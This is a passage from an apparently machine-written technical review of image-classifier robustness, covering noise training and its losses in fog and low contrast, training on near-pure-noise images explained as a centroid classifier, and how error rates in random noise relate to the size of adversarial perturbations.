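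Training on low-frequency noise does not necessarily protect a network against fog, even when the noise matches fog's frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. The network became more tolerant of low-frequency waves but did worse in fog at every severity. In the thickest fog, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the standard network. They suggest that a network can do without high frequencies but not low ones, because the low ones contain most of the information in a photograph. Fog also differs from the noise in that it always makes an image paler and never adds dark patches at random.

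Results on handwritten digits do not fit the frequency explanation either. Rusak and colleagues tested Gaussian noise training on MNIST-C, a version of MNIST with 15 corruptions, and accuracy in fog rose from 50% to 91%, so noise training does not always reduce accuracy in fog. Fog may affect digits differently from photographs because digits are bright strokes on a black background.

Noise training may also cause losses on photographs by teaching a network to ignore small differences in brightness, because noise causes so many of them. A low-contrast photograph is itself made up of small differences. This would explain why the losses grew so quickly as the contrast fell, but neither study tested it.

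Training on more varied image changes can avoid the losses. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, which applies a mix of changes such as rotations and colour shifts. They first removed its brightness and contrast changes, which also appear in the benchmark. Average accuracy on the CIFAR-10 corruptions was 86.1%, compared with 82.9% after noise training, and accuracy in fog rose to 94.6%. Noise training was still better on noise, with 92.3% accuracy on shot noise compared with 78.3% for AutoAugment.

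*Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) added single waves of different frequencies to a varied set of training augmentations. The resulting network was much less sensitive to single waves at all frequencies. Because it was trained on such waves, this result is weak evidence that it would be robust to corruptions absent from its training.

### Similarity between training and test corruptions

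The fog experiment shows that two corruptions can have the same frequencies and still affect a network differently. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured the similarity of image alterations by their effect on a network's responses. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10 with only routine image changes and recorded the values in its last hidden layer for clean images and for altered ones. They then averaged the difference over 100 images to represent each alteration as a point in the space of those values. Two alterations are similar if their points are close together, even if the code that produces them has nothing in common.

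Training usually involves many random alterations, so Mintun and colleagues needed to measure the distance between the full set of them and a single test corruption. They sampled 100,000 training alterations and used the distance from the corruption to the nearest one. A preliminary experiment had shown that the nearest alteration matters more than the average. When they trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

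They then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple image changes, such as shifts, rotations and colour changes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and test error was above 0.6, so training on more similar images generally meant fewer errors. Some similarities were unexpected. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something like motion blur, and networks trained this way did better on motion blur without being trained on it. Distance predicted little about test error for brightness.

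Removing the exact test corruptions from training is not enough for a fair test, because training may still include similar ones. Rusak and colleagues' score without the noise corruptions may still include corruptions similar to the training noise. Mintun and colleagues found that training with patches of Gaussian noise was similar to glass blur, which moves pixels at random. In Rusak and colleagues' results, glass blur showed the largest gain outside the noise corruptions.

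To test the idea on unfamiliar corruptions, Mintun and colleagues created 30 new ones and selected the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the severities so that a standard ResNet-50 performed about equally well on both sets.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the ten dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patches of Gaussian noise | 49.3% | 56.6% |
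| Learned noise from Rusak and colleagues, three pixels wide | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| AugMix, a varied mixture of image changes | 49.2% | 52.4% |

Training with noise patches reduced the error by 8.8 percentage points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new corruptions. Training with learned noise reduced it by 9.3 and 3.8 points, respectively. Most of the 3.8-point reduction came from one corruption, blue noise, which is random noise concentrated in fine detail. On blue noise, the network trained on learned noise had an error of 35.8%, compared with 68.6% for the standard network. On the other nine new corruptions, its average error was only 0.6 points lower than the standard network's.

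On three of the nine, it was clearly worse than the standard network. With brown noise, which consists mostly of broad, cloudy patches, its error was 41.0%, compared with 37.5% for the standard network. The errors were 75.5% and 71.7% with plasma, another cloud-like pattern, and 56.9% and 49.4% with a checkerboard of blanked-out squares. The first two results fit Yin and colleagues' explanation, since noise training improved tolerance of fine random patterns and reduced tolerance of broad ones. Blue noise and brown noise are both random but gave opposite results, so knowing that a corruption is "noise" is not enough to predict transfer.

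Mintun and colleagues' distance measure placed blue noise far from the ImageNet-C corruptions, although blue noise in principle resembles impulse noise. They acknowledge that the measure may have failed here. If so, the new set was less unfamiliar than intended, and the real loss of advantage may be larger. The network trained on learned noise was also a pretrained one from Rusak and colleagues, and its training settings differed from the standard network's, so small differences between the two mean little.

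Varied training did better but still lost some of its benefit. AugMix kept 5.3 percentage points of its 8.9-point gain. Mintun and colleagues argue that a broad mixture is more likely to include something similar to an unfamiliar corruption. They recommend splitting corruptions as one splits images, with some for training, others for choosing settings and a dissimilar set for the final test. Rusak and colleagues chose σ by its ImageNet-C score, which would not meet that standard. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) still treats the problem as unsolved, noting that training on corruptions can overfit to particular types.

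### Noise shaped like a known corruption

Independent pixel noise changes an image equally in every direction, whereas blur or fog changes it in particular directions. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested whether noise improves robustness more when it is strongest in the same directions as the corruption. They added the noise inside the network instead of to the input, partly because brain cells' responses to the same image vary from one viewing to the next.

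The researchers trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST. They passed each training image through it twice, once clean and once with a modification such as motion blur, and recorded how the values in the second convolutional layer changed. They used these changes to calculate a covariance matrix, which describes how much each value varies and which values tend to vary together. They then retrained only the later layers on clean images, adding Gaussian noise with that covariance to the second convolutional layer. If blur tends to raise one value and lower another, the noise does the same, so the later layers learn to give little weight to that combined change.

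The comparison noise was independent and equally strong for every value, and was scaled to the same average variance. The table gives accuracy at the second-highest of five severities.

| Modification | Noise shaped by that modification | Independent noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 82% | 62% | 59% |
| Impulse noise | 82% | 69% | 57% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 30% |
| Low contrast | 49% | 16% | 23% |
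| Snow | 79% | 49% | 50% |

Independent noise helped a little with noisy images but not with the other modifications, and it lowered accuracy on low-contrast images, much as Gaussian noise training did in the earlier studies. Shaped noise did better than independent noise in every row. In further runs, noise with a different strength for each value but no correlations did not help with motion blur, so the correlations were essential there. However, shaped noise did not help with elastic distortion, which bends parts of an image. Accuracy was 77% with shaped noise and 79% without noise.

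Shaped noise has an advantage over independent noise because it is designed using examples of the corruption that appears in the test. The obvious alternative is to train on the corrupted images directly. Preble and colleagues compared shaped noise with direct training only for deliberate attacks, where direct training worked better. Their results therefore do not show that shaped noise is the best use of such examples. Stronger shaped noise also reduced accuracy on clean images.

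They then shaped the noise with one modification and tested the network on another, at the highest severity. Gaussian and impulse noise were largely interchangeable, and noise shaped by snow substantially protected against changes in brightness. For most other pairs, including motion blur, rotation and blocked-out squares, noise shaped by a different modification was little or no better than no noise.

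## Training on images that are almost entirely noise

Heavy noise may do less harm in training images than in test images, because a network can combine the little information left in each of thousands of examples. Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained networks on badly damaged images with correct labels and then tested them on clean images.

The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST, which has the same format but shows handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes. Each dataset supplied 54,210 training images and 8,920 test images, with equal numbers from every class. Each pixel in the training images was replaced, with probability p, by a random number between 0 (black) and 1 (white). This noise resembles salt-and-pepper noise, but with every shade of grey. At p = 0.75, an image keeps the original values of about 196 of its 784 pixels, and nothing marks which ones.

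The networks were small and fully connected, with three hidden layers of 128 units. Each network trained for 20 passes through the data, and the noise in each image stayed the same on every pass. Tahmassebpur and colleagues repeated the training 100 times at each of 21 values of p, with new noise each time.

Networks trained with three quarters of the pixels replaced (p = 0.75) classified about 80 to 90% of clean MNIST images correctly and about 70 to 80% of clean images in the other two collections. At p = 0.8, accuracy was still about 70% or higher on all three, and it fell to the chance level of 10% only as p approached 1. Tahmassebpur and colleagues describe the training images at p = 0.75 as extremely difficult for people to recognise, but the networks were tested only on clean images and did not have to recognise the noisy ones either.

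### What survives in the averages

Suppose a pixel has an average brightness of 0.8 in one class and 0.2 in another, and p = 0.97. The noise averages 0.5, so the pixel's expected value is 0.509 in the first class and 0.491 in the second. This difference of 0.018 is invisible in a single image because the noise has a standard deviation of 0.29. But each class has 5,421 training images, and averaging them reduces the standard deviation to about 0.004. This makes the difference detectable, and hundreds of other pixels add further evidence.

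Information about combinations of pixels fades faster. Two classes might differ only in whether two particular pixels tend to be bright in the same image. A training image can show this only if both pixels are intact.

| Share of pixels replaced | Pixels intact | Pairs of pixels with both intact |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 6.25% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% |
| 97% | 3% | 0.09% |

When images are almost entirely noise, a network can learn much more easily from class averages than from combinations of pixels. Tahmassebpur and colleagues derive this result for very wide networks of any depth.

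### From a wide network to a centroid classifier

Each training step adjusts the weights to improve the output for some training images, which also changes the output for other images. The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly a training step on one image changes the output for another, so it describes how similar the two images are to the network. The kernel of an ordinary network changes during training, but each weight needs to move less in a wider network, and in the limit of infinite width the kernel stays fixed.

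Training an infinitely wide network with squared error gives the same result as kernel regression, in which

score for class i = Σₐ k(x, xₐ) cₐ.

Here x is the test image, xₐ is a training image, k is the kernel and the sum runs over all N training images. The coefficients cₐ take the values that make the score 1 for every training image in class i and 0 for every other training image. (Koistinen and Holmstrom's kernel regression is a different method.)

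For the derivation, Tahmassebpur and colleagues rescale each clean image so that its pixel values average 0 and their squares average 1. The overlap between two images is the average product of their corresponding pixel values. It is 1 for identical images and about 0 for unrelated ones. A fully connected network's kernel depends on the images only through these overlaps, including each image's overlap with itself.

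At p = 1, the training images are pure noise. The overlap between any two is about 0, with random deviations of about 1/√784, or 0.036. Without these deviations, every pair of training images would have the same kernel value and the test image would be equally similar to all of them, so swapping any two training images would leave the kernel unchanged.

This symmetry determines the coefficients. For a large training set with C equally common classes, they are proportional to 1 − 1/C for images in class i and −1/C for all others. With ten classes, that is 0.9 for a tenth of the images and −0.1 for the rest. The positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and the small remainder is the same for every class, so no class has an advantage.

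If a small share of the signal, 1 − p, survives, the overlap between the clean test image and a noisy training image changes by 1 − p times the test image's overlap with the clean original. The overlap between two different training images changes by only (1 − p)² times the overlap of their originals, because both images keep only that share of their signal. At p = 0.97, the factors are 0.03 and 0.0009. The calculation drops the term with the smaller factor, so the coefficients keep the same pattern. Only the similarity between the test image and each training image changes, in proportion to the clean overlap.

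Adding up these changes with coefficients of 1 − 1/C and −1/C gives

score for class i ≈ constant + B(1 − p)(N/C) × overlap of x with (average of class i − average of all images).

The average of all images shifts every class's score equally, so the network predicts the class whose average has the largest overlap with the test image. This makes it a centroid classifier. For example, take a four-pixel test image with values 1, −1, 1, −1. Its overlap with a class average of 0.8, −0.6, 0.6, −0.8 is 0.7, and its overlap with a class average of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 is 0, so the network predicts the first class.

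Tahmassebpur and colleagues also call this rule "nearest-class-mean", but the class with the largest overlap is guaranteed to have the nearest average only if the class averages are vectors of equal length. Otherwise, the overlap rule favours classes with longer averages, which are usually those whose images look most alike.

The number of layers, the activation function and the type of noise affect the factor B but not the form of the rule. If B were negative, the network would choose the class that the test image resembled least. Tahmassebpur and colleagues prove that B cannot be negative with rescaled images and noise of mean 0 and variance 1. The proof does not cover the raw pixel values used in their first experiment, but accuracy there was far above chance, which rules out a negative B.

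### The signal-to-noise law

The accidental overlaps between the test image and the training noise add a random amount to each class's score. The standard deviation of this amount grows in proportion to √(N/(Cd)), where d is the number of pixels. The useful part of the score grows in proportion to (1 − p)N/C. Dividing the useful part by the random part and squaring gives the signal-to-noise ratio,

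SNR ∝ (1 − p)² d N/C.

More examples per class and more pixels both help because the signals add up while the noise partly cancels. With p = 0.97, d = 784, N = 4,000 and C = 10, the expression is 0.0009 × 784 × 400, or about 282. Predicting accuracy from this number requires a constant that the law leaves out, which depends on the network and on how distinct the class averages are. If the surviving signal halves, to 1.5%, the expression falls to about 71, and restoring its original value takes four times as many examples, or 16,000.

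A simplified model from the same study shows what such a change does to accuracy. The true class's score has a lead of s standard deviations, the other classes have no lead, and all the scores vary independently. The probability that the true class still has the highest score is

accuracy = ∫ φ(u) Φ(u + s)^(C − 1) du,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a value below a given point. For ten classes, the formula gives the following results.

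| Lead of the true class, in standard deviations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 90% |

The lead is proportional to 1 − p, so halving the surviving signal could reduce the lead from 2 to 1 and accuracy from 67% to 34%. This helps explain why accuracy falls so steeply near p = 1.

To test the law, Tahmassebpur and colleagues kept p at 0.97 and trained networks on 1,000 to 4,000 MNIST images. They also enlarged the images from 28 by 28 pixels up to 64 by 64, which spreads each part of a digit over more pixels, each with its own noise, without adding detail. For 500 test images, they divided the square of the true class's average score by the variance of that score over 20 noisy training sets. The law predicts that this ratio rises with N × d along a line of slope 1 on logarithmic axes, and the measured slope was 1.03.

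This test varied N × d about 21-fold but kept p and C fixed. The slope is therefore evidence for the effects of more examples and more pixels, but not for the factor (1 − p)² or the effect of more classes. The claim that half the signal requires four times as many examples depends partly on the theory.

### Tests of the centroid rule

In the first experiment, at p of about 0.9, the networks matched the accuracy of a centroid classifier built from clean images. This is weak evidence that they followed the same rule. The centroid classifier's accuracy did not depend on p, and the networks' accuracy fell from above that level to chance, so the two had to match at some p.

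A stronger test compares the scores themselves. For this test, Tahmassebpur and colleagues matched the experiment more closely to the theory, with 2,048 units per hidden layer, squared error, rescaled images and 4,000 training images. They fitted the formula

score = a(1 − p) × centred overlap + b + c × random number

at p = 0.97, where the centred overlap is the overlap from the derivation, with the average of all images subtracted. They used 100 noisy training sets and trained 50 networks on each. The same a and b had to fit every class and all 10,000 test images, and they reproduced the average scores almost exactly on all three collections. With the constants from p = 0.97, the formula also closely predicted accuracy between p = 0.9 and p = 1.

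The near-perfect match is for scores averaged over 5,000 networks. A single network trained on one noisy set is a centroid classifier with random errors in its scores, which lower its accuracy.

The centroid description fails below p of about 0.9, where the networks were more accurate than its formula predicts, and the gap widened as the noise decreased. The networks may have begun to use combinations of pixels, which survive much more often at p = 0.75 than at p = 0.97, but the study does not identify what else they learned. All the tests of this limit used 4,000 training images, and the limit might shift with larger training sets.

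Tahmassebpur and colleagues also ran experiments with additive Gaussian noise. They scaled the image and the noise to a standard deviation of 1 each, then mixed them in proportions of 1 − p to p, so at p = 0.97 the noise was about 32 times as strong as what remained of the image. The formula again matched the average scores on all three collections, including the fall in accuracy as p approached 1. As before, the scores visibly departed from the formula below p of about 0.9. On MNIST at p = 0.97, accuracy rose with more training images and more pixels, as the law predicts.

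The same value of p can mean different noise severity in the two models. At p = 0.5, additive noise is as strong as the remaining image, whereas with replacement noise, the random part of the image is about 1.7 times as strong as the part that follows the original. Near p = 1 the difference is small, which is one reason the two sets of results look so similar.

The rule also held in other fully connected networks. A deeper network with rectified linear units gave average scores that fitted the formula, and its accuracy broadly followed the predicted curve. Networks with erf, GELU, Swish and tanh activation functions had very similar accuracy on MNIST with additive noise, although tanh and Swish did modestly better in the heaviest noise.

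### Noise in the test images as well

Tahmassebpur and colleagues also added replacement noise to the MNIST test images. For a given level of test noise, the networks that did best were those trained with roughly the same amount. Whatever level of noise they were trained on, though, networks did better on clean test images than on noisy ones. These results are averages over 20 repetitions for each level of training noise.

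A centroid classifier would also do best on clean test images, because it computes fixed weighted sums of the pixels and noise only adds random variation to those sums. But the ResNet-50 that Khorasani and colleagues trained on noisy pictures of animals did much better on new noisy pictures than on clean ones, so it must have come to depend on the noise somehow.

When the level of test noise is unknown, Tahmassebpur and colleagues suggest training at p of about 0.65, which gave the highest accuracy averaged over all levels from 0 to 1. That average counts every level equally, including levels close to pure noise, where no network can do well, so someone who expected mostly light noise would want a lower p. The 0.65 figure also comes from only one collection of digits and one kind of noise.

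Unlike in the first experiment, these networks were trained with new noise added to each image on every pass. The derivation of the centroid rule assumes a fixed set of noisy images, so it does not cover this case. DeOliveira, Chakroborty and colleagues note in *Neural Tangent Kernels Under Stochastic Data Augmentation* that the classical theory of the kernel makes the same assumption, although modern training often adds new noise as it runs. New noise on each pass should make class averages easier to estimate, since 20 passes provide 20 noisy versions of each image.

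### When class averages give the best possible error

On some noisy problems, no method can do better than a centroid rule. *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture* (Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) studies two classes that each consist of one unknown pattern plus Gaussian noise. The patterns are opposites, v/√d and −v/√d, where v is a list of d standard normal random numbers, so they are about 2 apart. The noise has variance Δ in each coordinate and affects training and test examples alike.

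With Δ = 1, a classifier that knew both patterns would make errors 15.9% of the time, by the two-pattern formula. A real learner has to estimate the patterns from n noisy examples. If the classes are equally common, the lowest error that any method can then reach is

Φ(−√(α / (Δ(Δ + α)))),

where α = n/d is the number of training examples per dimension.

| Training examples per dimension | Lowest possible error at Δ = 1 |
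|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.2% |
| 1 | 24.0% |
| 2 | 20.7% |
| 10 | 17.0% |
| Unlimited | 15.9% |

Noise in the test examples accounts for the 15.9% error, and any error above that comes from having too few training examples. At one training example per dimension, unlimited training data would eliminate about a third of the errors.

A simple method reaches these limits when n and d are large. It multiplies each training example by 1 or −1, according to its class, and averages the results. It then assigns a new example to the class whose estimated pattern it overlaps more.

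Mignacco and colleagues compare this method with ordinary training of a linear classifier with a penalty on squared weights. With almost no penalty, training on squared error did worst when the number of examples equalled the number of dimensions. For two equally common classes, a stronger penalty reduced the error, and an infinitely strong one gave the lowest possible error.

An extreme penalty works here because it keeps the weights close to zero. All the training examples then have nearly the same margin, so each pushes the weights towards its own class's side by nearly the same amount. The resulting weights are tiny but point in the same direction as the class average, and with two balanced classes only the direction matters. With a weaker penalty, some examples influence the weights much more than others, and the classifier partly fits their noise.

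Heavy training noise has the same effect on a linear model with squared error, because noise in that model acts as a penalty on squared weights. Least squares normally starts from the difference between the class averages and corrects it for how much the pixels vary and which ones vary together. Strong independent noise adds the same large variance to every pixel, so the correction becomes almost the same in every direction and the model's weights nearly follow the difference between the class averages.

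The result depends on the two classes being equally common. If one class makes up 40% of the examples, an extreme penalty produces an error of 40%, because the classifier assigns everything to the larger class. The penalty shrinks the weights but not the constant added to the classifier's score, so when the penalty is large enough, the constant alone determines the predicted class. Averaging still reaches the lowest possible error if it uses the right constant. Even when both classes are equally likely, a finite sample usually contains slightly more of one than the other, so Mignacco and colleagues recommend tuning the penalty instead of making it as large as possible.

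A similar bias appears in the general formula of Tahmassebpur and colleagues. When images are nearly pure noise, a wide network's score for each class is roughly the class's share of the training data plus a small contribution from the image. In an unbalanced training set, the most common class therefore starts with an advantage that a weak signal may not overcome. Their main experiments avoided this by using equal numbers of images from each class.

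Averaging can also be the best method with more than two classes. *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification* (2020) proves this for large, balanced problems in which the class patterns are equally long and at right angles. But *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) finds that a classifier with no penalty can do better than averaging when variation in one direction dominates strongly enough and there are many more dimensions than examples.

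Each class of real images contains many different pictures, rather than one pattern plus noise as in these models. The proofs therefore do not show that the networks trained at p = 0.97 reached the lowest possible error.

### Larger networks and photographs

Tahmassebpur and colleagues tested only fully connected networks on small grey images, not convolutional networks, transformers (networks that learn which parts of an input to relate to one another) or natural photographs. They expect the argument to apply to any design that has a fixed kernel at infinite width and for which pure-noise examples are interchangeable. A convolutional network might still rely mainly on the class averages of its training images but compare those averages with a test image differently, for example by allowing for small shifts in position.

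The theory also assumes that the network starts from random weights. Many image classifiers start from weights pretrained on clean photographs, so their kernels may respond to shapes and textures as well as to pixel values. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned such a network, VGG-19, which still had difficulty learning when its training photographs had an SSNR of 0.1. They did not compare it with a centroid classifier.

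The choice of images may matter more than the choice of network. The digits and clothes in the MNIST-like collections are centred on plain backgrounds, so an average 0 still looks like a 0. Photographs show cats in many positions, sizes and colours, and an average of thousands of them would probably be a blur much like the average for dogs. If two classes had identical averages, the centroid rule could not tell them apart, however many training images it had. Tahmassebpur and colleagues say that accuracy depends on the data and that their results do not show robustness to heavy training noise on every collection of images.

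## What mistakes in random noise reveal about deliberate attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The change can be too faint for people to see because the attacker chooses its direction. Noise usually changes an image much more, but in a random direction. Even so, a network's error rate on noisy images can give a good estimate of how small a successful attack can be.

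Ford and colleagues derive this estimate from a simple geometric picture. Suppose that the points a network misclassifies fill a half-space, which means everything on the far side of a flat boundary, and that a correctly classified image lies at distance d from the boundary. The shortest successful attack goes straight to the boundary and has length d. Gaussian noise causes an error only if it moves the image at least that far in the same direction. By the same reasoning as for two known patterns, the error rate is μ = Φ(−d/σ). Solving for the distance gives

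d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal random number falls below with probability μ.

If a network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is −σΦ⁻¹(0.01) = 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. Adding dimensions lengthens the noise without changing the distance to the error.

| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
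|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

Reducing the error rate in noise from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance from the original image to the nearest error. A network can therefore seem almost perfect in noise and still have errors very close to the original image.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the sigma at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with an attack that follows the slopes of the network's output. Most images were close to the line the formula predicts. The largest departures came from a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training (training on attacked images with correct labels). Its errors were farther away than predicted. The measured distances are upper limits because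 a search can miss the nearest error.

In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula estimates that the nearest such error is 0.246 from the photograph, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so the estimate for one wrong class can be much larger than the distance to an error in another.

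### Boundaries of any shape

The formula can fail when the boundary is not flat. For example, a network might misclassify every input more than 5.54 from a CIFAR-10 image and none closer. It would get about half of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1 wrong, although no small change to the clean image could cause an error. But almost all the noisy copies would lie within 0.2 of the boundary, so tiny changes to the correctly classified ones would cause errors.

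The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a bound that holds for error regions of any shape. If noise causes errors with a probability μ below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A half-space error region keeps noisy copies as far from errors as possible. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 therefore guarantees that half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, for any network. The theorem does not bound the distance from the clean image to an error, for which the half-space formula remains an approximation.

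Ford and colleagues estimated these distances for five networks, using 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, and found that the distances were already close to the theoretical maximum. To become much more resistant to attacks on noisy images, the networks would therefore have to make fewer errors in noise. To reach a median distance of 0.5 at σ = 0.1, a network could misclassify at most about one in 3.5 million noisy copies.

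### Why random noise seldom finds an attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*. They trained small convolutional networks to distinguish pairs of classes and attacked each image. For each image on which the attack succeeded, they then tried 2,000 random changes drawn from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the attack's length. Nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is close to its surface, so most of the changes were almost as long as the radius.

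The table gives medians over class pairs for test images. The last three columns show the share of successfully attacked images for which at least one of the 2,000 random changes caused an error.

| Images | Attack succeeded | Noise up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
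| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |

Attacks also succeeded on at least 94% of ImageNet photographs against two pretrained networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Random noise up to 10 times the length of the attack perturbations caused errors on only 2.5% of those photographs for ResNet-50 and 1.4% for VGG-19. Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to detect vulnerability. They also prove that, near a flat boundary, the chance that a random change causes an error shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

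The two studies are compatible because that proof fixes the length of the noise, while Ford and colleagues fix sigma and let the length grow with the number of dimensions. In the CIFAR-10 example, noise 24 times as long as the shortest attack causes errors 1% of the time. If the noise is 10 times as long, the half-space formula gives about one error in 70 million draws.

The CIFAR-10 networks in the table failed much more often than that. Part of the reason may be that the attack did not find the shortest change, since Sutton and colleagues measured the distance along a single direction for each image. If the true distance were about 0.6 times the measured one, the formula would predict at least one error in 2,000 draws for roughly half of the images. Curved boundaries could also explain the extra errors.

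A noise test that finds no errors is only weak evidence of safety. If the true error rate is μ, the chance of seeing no errors in N draws is (1 − μ)^N. For 1,000 draws, this chance falls to 5% when μ is about 0.3%, so a tester can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 0.3%. The half-space formula converts this upper limit on the error rate into a minimum distance to the nearest error.

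| Noisy copies, all classified correctly | Upper limit on the error rate | Minimum distance at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.34 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.45 |

A thousand correct answers therefore suggest only that the nearest error is at least about 0.27 away, a twentieth of the length of the noise. Even this bound depends on the half-space assumption. If the errors instead form a thin spike that reaches almost to the image, random noise will hardly ever hit it. Although frequent errors in noise are good evidence that small attacks exist, a lack of errors does not rule them out.

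### Between random and deliberate changes

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied changes that are partly random and partly deliberate. They picked m random directions in an n-dimensional space and looked for the smallest change that combined only those directions and caused an error. When m = 1, the change must lie along a single random line, and when m = n, the attacker can choose any direction.

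If an attacker can change an image only within a random m-dimensional subspace of its n dimensions, the best available change near a flat boundary moves about √(m/n) towards the boundary per unit of length. It therefore has to be about √(n/m) times as long as the shortest unrestricted attack. For a CIFAR-10 image, this factor is about 55 for a single random direction, 10 when the attacker controls 1% of the dimensions and 2 when the attacker controls a quarter. The factor for a single direction varies widely, because a random line may run almost parallel to the boundary.

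Fawzi and colleagues proved that the rule also holds approximately for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They then tested it on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with m between a hundredth and a quarter of n. On average, the changes were between 0 and 10% longer than predicted. This is strong evidence that the boundaries are nearly flat around most images, and it helps explain why Ford and colleagues' formula worked so well. It also means noise with only a small deliberate component can be far more harmful than purely random noise of the same length.

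### A task with a known correct boundary

Nobody can calculate where one class of photographs should end and another begin. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided this problem by using computer-drawn curves and having the network decide whether each curve crossed itself. A program generated each curve from a list of numbers, so they could compute the right answer exactly. They could also adjust the numbers until the right answer changed, to estimate how close each drawing was to the correct boundary.

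A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million drawings of 60 by 60 pixels reached 98.75% accuracy on new ones. Its ordinary mistakes were mostly on difficult drawings. About 53% of the drawings it misclassified were within the smallest distance tested from the correct boundary, compared with 6% of all drawings. But an attack of length 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. The attack succeeded on almost any drawing, including curves with large, obvious loops.

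Kindermans and Staats then trained the same kind of network with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.08, which has a typical length of 4.8. Accuracy under the same attack rose to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were mostly on drawings close to the correct boundary. They suggest that most successful attacks produce images unlike anything in the training data, and that noise training teaches the network to classify such images. A second experiment supports this explanation. When an attack could alter only the numbers that generate a curve, so the result was still an ordinary drawing, accuracy never fell below 94.8%, even without noise training.

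The protection weakened slightly in larger images. Drawings of 120 by 120 pixels have four times as many pixels as drawings of 60 by 60, so an attack that changes each pixel by the same amount is twice as long. At this length of 0.30, the noise-trained network's accuracy was 88.52%. Kindermans and Staats expect the method to be harder to scale to more dimensions, because the network has to learn the right answer in a much larger volume around each image.

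Their network was also trained on about 55 times as many images as ImageNet contains, all correctly labelled. Noise training protected Ford and colleagues' networks much less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, perhaps partly because a network with only 50,000 training images can memorise each picture despite the noise.

### Whether the two kinds of robustness improve together

If real boundaries are nearly flat, training that reduces errors in noise should also push the nearest error farther away, and training against attacks should also reduce errors in noise. Ford and colleagues found both effects. Noise training did more to raise the sigma at which a network had a 1% error rate, and adversarial training did more to increase the distance to the nearest error. On CIFAR-10, both methods also raised average accuracy on the benchmark corruptions, but both lowered accuracy in fog and low contrast. At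 the most severe contrast level, the adversarially trained network reached 55.3% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for the standard network.

Ford and colleagues propose noise as an easy check on new defences against attacks. Several published defences for ImageNet, such as compressing or randomly resizing the input, seemed to work only because they disrupted the gradients that attacks follow. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have raised doubts early. But the test can also cast doubt on a defence that works. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small attacks but did no better in noise, because its boundaries did not fit the half-space picture.

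Rusak and colleagues found a clearer conflict on ImageNet-C. Adversarially trained versions of two large networks did much worse than the ordinary ones.

| Network and training | All 15 corruptions | Without the three noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 29.1% | 32.0% |
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| ResNet-152, adversarial | 35.0% | 35.9% |

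The two columns together imply that ResNet-50's average accuracy on the noise corruptions fell from about 27% to about 17.5%, so the losses were not limited to fog and contrast. ResNet-152 lost only about two points on noise.

Much of ResNet-50's loss reflected lower accuracy on all images, including clean ones. In another test, the adversarially trained version classified 60.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.2% for the ordinary one. On ImageNet-C, the two versions kept similar shares of their clean accuracy, 48% and 52% respectively. The half-space formula also relates the nearest error to noise that rarely causes mistakes, whereas the noise in ImageNet-C makes these networks fail on most images. The results therefore don't disprove the formula, but they show that training against small attacks can leave a network worse at recognising images in heavy noise.

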